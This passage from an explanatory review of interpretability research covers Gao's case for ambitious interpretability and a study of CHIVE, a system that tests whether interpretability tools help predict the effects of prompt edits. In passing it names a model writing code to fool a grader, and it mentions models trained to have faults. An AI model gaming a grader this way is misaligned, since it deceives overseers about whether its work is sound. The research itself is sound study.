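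Gao also argues that ambitious work does get feedback. Researchers can test, for instance, whether a circuit still reproduces a model's behaviour under increasingly strict ablations. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests so far, which leaves plenty of room for measurable progress. As a sign of progress already made, Gao compares the IOI circuit with circuits found in sparse models. The IOI circuit contains more than two dozen whole attention heads of 64 channels each, while the sparse circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because the sparse models were built to be easy to interpret.

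One reader replied that no person could hold every detail of an AI system in mind, and that if Gao would settle for good partial answers, the goal hardly differed from the pragmatic one. The reader still wanted ambitious projects to continue, partly because their results seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

A study from Anthropic's fellows programme tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had picked in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system called CHIVE, which works in four steps:

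1. Run a model on a chosen set of prompts, drawing 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an AI agent run 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one it edits the prompt, draws new responses, and measures how much more or less often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have an independent judge, also automated, score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

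In one case, the model Gemma made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameter names misled it. If this explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. The researchers treat only the measured outcomes of such edits as fact, because the written explanations may be incomplete or partly wrong.

They then gave another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the transcript, the behaviour and one proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also consult a tool up to five times. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, an "activation oracle" that answers questions about activations, and a natural-language autoencoder that translates them into text. None of the predictors with tools did better than one that only read the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, even after several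 attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better.

The tools sometimes helped. In the coding example, one tool's output indicated that Gemma was probably generating a random whole number between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the parameter names. But in other cases the output missed the relevant information or was misleading, and this cancelled out the gains. The output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but it almost never showed whether one caused the other.

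Karvonen and colleagues chose these three tools because each had helped in earlier tests on models specially trained to have faults. So success on one proxy task didn't carry over to another that was closer to ordinary use. Pragmatic researchers therefore also face the problem of external validity, and have to test for it in the same way.

The study is a limited guide to practice. Anyone who can run the model could try the edit, whereas Anthropic mostly uses such tools when it can't check the answer. Most of the behaviours were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, and a more sophisticated one, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have a clearer internal representation. The researchers still think the tools can provide valuable evidence about internal states, but they advise treating any causal claim based on the tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms it.

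None of this is direct evidence against minimal tasks. The predictors could read activations but not change them, so the study didn't test patching, ablation or any circuit. If anything, it illustrates why researchers intervene, because the tools didn't show the causal link that interventions are designed to reveal. Researchers could test minimal tasks by finding a component through patching on matched prompts, using it to predict the effects of edits to realistic prompts, and checking whether those predictions are more accurate than predictions from the transcript alone.

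CHIVE also establishes its facts through controlled comparison, between a prompt and an edited version of it. But it doesn't use short, fixed answers, so its measurements are noisier. If a behaviour occurs about half the time, the difference between two sets of 30 responses has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so only large effects can be distinguished from noise. An edit to a long, natural prompt may also change more than the researcher intends. Karvonen and colleagues note that it is often difficult to design an edit that isolates the suspected cause.

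Realistic data had a clearer advantage when they used it for training. They taught two Qwen models to predict whether edits would change their own behaviour, using thousands of cases that CHIVE had found. Both models became much better at judging whether a hint planted in a question had influenced their answer, although the training included no such hints. Earlier studies had trained models on planted hints alone, and any improvement carried over only narrowly, for example from one format of hint to another. This suggests that varied, natural examples are better for teaching a skill that has to work in many settings, which is a different purpose from finding which component causes an effect.
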